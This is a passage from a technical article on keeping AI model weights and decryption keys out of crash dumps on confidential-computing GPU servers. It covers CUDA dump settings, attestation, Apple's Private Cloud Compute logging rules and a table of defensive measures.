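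Engineers lose little by leaving the memory out of a dump. In one case that You describes, a fault in vLLM appeared with a new model, GLM-4.5V. The original error message pointed to code that passes data between GPUs, but a GPU dump identified a different function, which assumed that two of the model's dimensions were always equal. Finding that function was, in You's view, enough to solve the bug. The settings that You recommends for such dumps exclude all four kinds of memory in the table.

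Leaving the weights out of a crash dump largely serves both security and debugging, which is unusual for crash dumps. The weights take up nearly all the space in the file and are of very little use to an engineer investigating an invalid address. A fault that depends on the values themselves, such as a calculation that produces impossible numbers, would be harder to diagnose without them.

#### The core dump that follows

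Excluding GPU memory from the GPU dump does not affect the ordinary core dump in step 5, which comes from main memory and may still contain the data encryption key, users' prompts and any weights left in a buffer.

The flag `skip_abort` prevents this second dump by stopping CUDA from aborting the program. But You found a serious bug in the flag that could let the program ignore the GPU's error and continue with corrupted data, which You calls "unacceptable for training tasks". A better solution is to let the program abort but prevent the core dump by setting the program's dumpable flag to 0. In any case, You found little useful information in the core dump.

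CUDA also lets a program register a function to run when a GPU dump begins. CUDA collects no data until that function finishes. A programmer could use the function to overwrite the data encryption key, as long as the program has the address of every copy. The function would not help with a crash that starts on the main processor, because no GPU dump would begin.

#### Dumps without a crash

If an operator sets `CUDA_ENABLE_USER_TRIGGERED_COREDUMP` to 1, CUDA creates a named pipe for each program, and writing to the pipe produces a GPU dump. Engineers can trigger a dump this way when a GPU function hangs without failing. A later article, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, covers such hangs. On a production server, anyone with permission to write to the pipe could copy the model's weights at any time by triggering a dump.

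A program can turn GPU dumps off through CUDA, but environment variables set before CUDA starts permanently override this setting. Someone who can edit a server's startup settings can therefore turn on full GPU dumps even if the programmer tried to prevent them. The program could check for these variables at startup and refuse to fetch the key if it finds any. The dumpable flag works the opposite way, since a program can set it for itself whatever the administrator has chosen.

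One fault can also produce several dumps. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs share a GPU. If one of them triggers a GPU dump, the others fail too, and each writes its own dump if its operator has turned the feature on. A fault in a small test program could cause a server on the same GPU to write its model's weights to a dump.

An operator who needs a full dump can encrypt it as CUDA produces it. If `CUDA_COREDUMP_FILE` starts with a pipe symbol, CUDA sends the dump to a command instead of a file. NVIDIA's example compresses the data with `gzip`, but the command could instead encrypt it with a public key, so the plaintext would never reach the disk. CUDA does not fill in the time or process ID in such a command, so the operator has to keep later dumps from overwriting earlier ones.

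NVIDIA and You warn that turning on GPU dumps can slow a program down even when nothing fails. You advises against using them in production and suggests turning them on only after engineers can reliably reproduce a fault. This advice is about speed, but following it also keeps GPU dumps off the servers with the most valuable weights.

### What confidential GPUs allow

NVIDIA's data centre GPUs have had confidential computing features since the H100. NVIDIA describes three modes. In CC-Off, the GPU works normally, without the protections. In CC-On, all the protections are active and the GPU's performance counters are off, since an attacker could learn secrets from them. CC-DevTools is for developers measuring or debugging their programs. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of slides, describes the protections in this mode as off, although the driver handles data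 as it does in CC-On. An operator cannot change the mode while the GPU is running.

NVIDIA's statements about GPU dumps in these modes have changed:

- In February 2024, NVIDIA (2024) listed "GPU Crash Dump" as supported on confidential H100s, but not its debugger.
- In late 2025, NVIDIA (2025) told developers that the GPU's firewalls block tools such as Nsight Systems, which measures performance, in confidential mode.
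- The 2026 debugger manual allows GPU dumps under confidential computing "only with devtools mode". But its list of known problems describes debugging on recent confidential systems as unstable and adds that GPU dumps are "expected to work", without naming a mode.

The devtools rule is the most specific of these, so it is probably the best guide to current systems. The remark among the known problems may refer to the same mode. An owner who relies on the GPU not producing a dump should still test this by deliberately causing a fault with dummy weights loaded.

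The rule would protect weights well, provided that the key server refuses GPUs in devtools mode, just as it refuses guests in hardware debug mode. NVIDIA says that a GPU in devtools mode "will be clearly identified" and will fail attestation. In CC-On, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, normally after attestation, but in devtools mode the GPU is ready automatically. If the key server doesn't check the mode, a badly configured server could load the real weights onto an unprotected GPU without any error.

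Confidential mode on the GPU does not affect core dumps from the guest, which can still contain the key and decrypted weights.

### Separating the key from the model

The server in the example needs the data encryption key only while it loads the weights. At 2 GB per second, loading takes 70 seconds. If the server then erases the key completely and runs for 30 days, the key is in memory for about 1/37,000 of that time. But crashes are not evenly spread. A wrong file format or a lack of memory is likely to cause a failure during loading, when the key is still in memory.

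A developer can also use a separate loader program to handle the key, so that the much larger program that serves users never has it. The loader fetches the key, decrypts the weights and copies them to the GPU, then shares that GPU memory with the serving program. A core dump of the serving program would contain prompts and answers but no key. The loader has to keep running, because the shared memory becomes invalid if it exits, so it has to erase the key from its own memory.

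CUDA's method for sharing GPU memory between programs works when a guest has a single confidential GPU, but NVIDIA does not support it in the mode that gives one guest eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. In that mode, the loader would have to pass the weights through shared main memory. A default core dump includes this memory, so both programs should exclude it with `MADV_DONTDUMP`.

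Engineers can often reproduce a GPU fault without the real weights. The GLM-4.5V bug depended on the model's dimensions, so a model of the same shape with random weights should also have triggered it. vLLM can load random weights for testing, so an engineer can make full dumps in a debugging environment without exposing anything valuable. However, a fault that depends on particular values or on a user's prompt may not recur.

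### Crash data in private AI services

Companies that promise to keep AI conversations private must also decide how to handle server crashes. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs models for Apple devices on Apple's servers. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's description of the system, requires the company to collect error logs and server measurements in ways that "do not undermine privacy protections". Apple also rules out privileged access that would let its engineers bypass those protections while a server is running.

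According to Apple's announcement, quoted in Gruber (2024), the servers cannot enable Developer Mode and do not include the tools that debugging requires. They also have no general-purpose logging. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance and audited can leave a server. SecurityWeek reports that Apple has published the source code of the program that filters these logs, so outside researchers can check it for mistakes.

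These rules seem to prohibit sending a full core dump to an engineer, because raw memory has no fixed structure that anyone could audit in advance. A short crash record with a few set fields, such as the program's version and the function that failed, could meet them. Apple wrote the rules to protect users' data, but they should also prevent dumps from leaking the model's weights.

Microsoft, Google and Meta have also built AI services on confidential hardware, and Anthropic has worked on a design for confidential inference, which means running a model without exposing the data to the host. A customer or a model developer could ask any such provider:

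- Can a crash make the guest's kernel, the serving program or the GPU write out memory?
- If so, where does the file go, and who has the key to it?
- Which crash records leave the guest, and can outsiders inspect the program that filters them?
- Does attestation cover the dump settings, including the environment variables for GPU dumps?

A crash handler can send the contents of memory off a server without anyone logging in, so a general promise that staff cannot log in leaves these questions unanswered.

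### Protecting weights from dumps

RAND, a US research organisation, recommended in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that developers keep all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, and use confidential computing to protect weights in use. A full dump undermines these measures because it creates an untracked plaintext copy of the weights, which may be saved to a folder that many engineers can read.

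A developer could apply the same recommendations to crash data by treating any dump from a model server as a copy of the weights, unless a test has shown otherwise. For a production server, that suggests the following settings:

| Measure | What it protects | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Check the attestation of both guest and GPU before releasing the key | Weights on a machine in debug mode | Dumps that the guest itself writes |
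| Set the dumpable flag to 0 before fetching the key | The key and weights in main memory | Kernel crash dumps and GPU dumps |
| Turn kdump off or encrypt its output | Everything in the guest's main memory | Copies that engineers decrypt later |
| Leave GPU dumps off, or use `log_only` | Weights in GPU memory | The core dump, if the program aborts |
| Fix the CUDA variables in a measured, read-only image | The GPU settings above | Changes by someone who controls the running guest |
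| Erase the key after loading | The encrypted file, for most of the server's life | Crashes during loading |

The dumpable flag and the GPU settings matter most because they prevent the two dumps most likely to contain the whole model. Engineers lose little debugging information by using them, since they can get the type and location of most GPU faults from the log.

There seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a model's weights through a crash dump. This is less likely than the theft of a password because GPU dumps are off by default, a full one is inconveniently large, and attackers may have easier methods. Meta's LLaMA weights, for example, spread online in 2023 after Meta shared them with researchers and someone posted a copy. But Microsoft's failure to explain the loss of its signing key suggests that a company that does not log access to its dumps might never discover such a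 theft.

An attacker might be able to steal a model's weights even if the dump contains neither the weights nor their decryption key. A model server's core dump could contain a credential for the storage where the developer keeps its models, as Cariad's heap dump contained one for the storage that held its vehicle data. If the developer's storage also holds an unencrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from testing or training, the attacker could download it.
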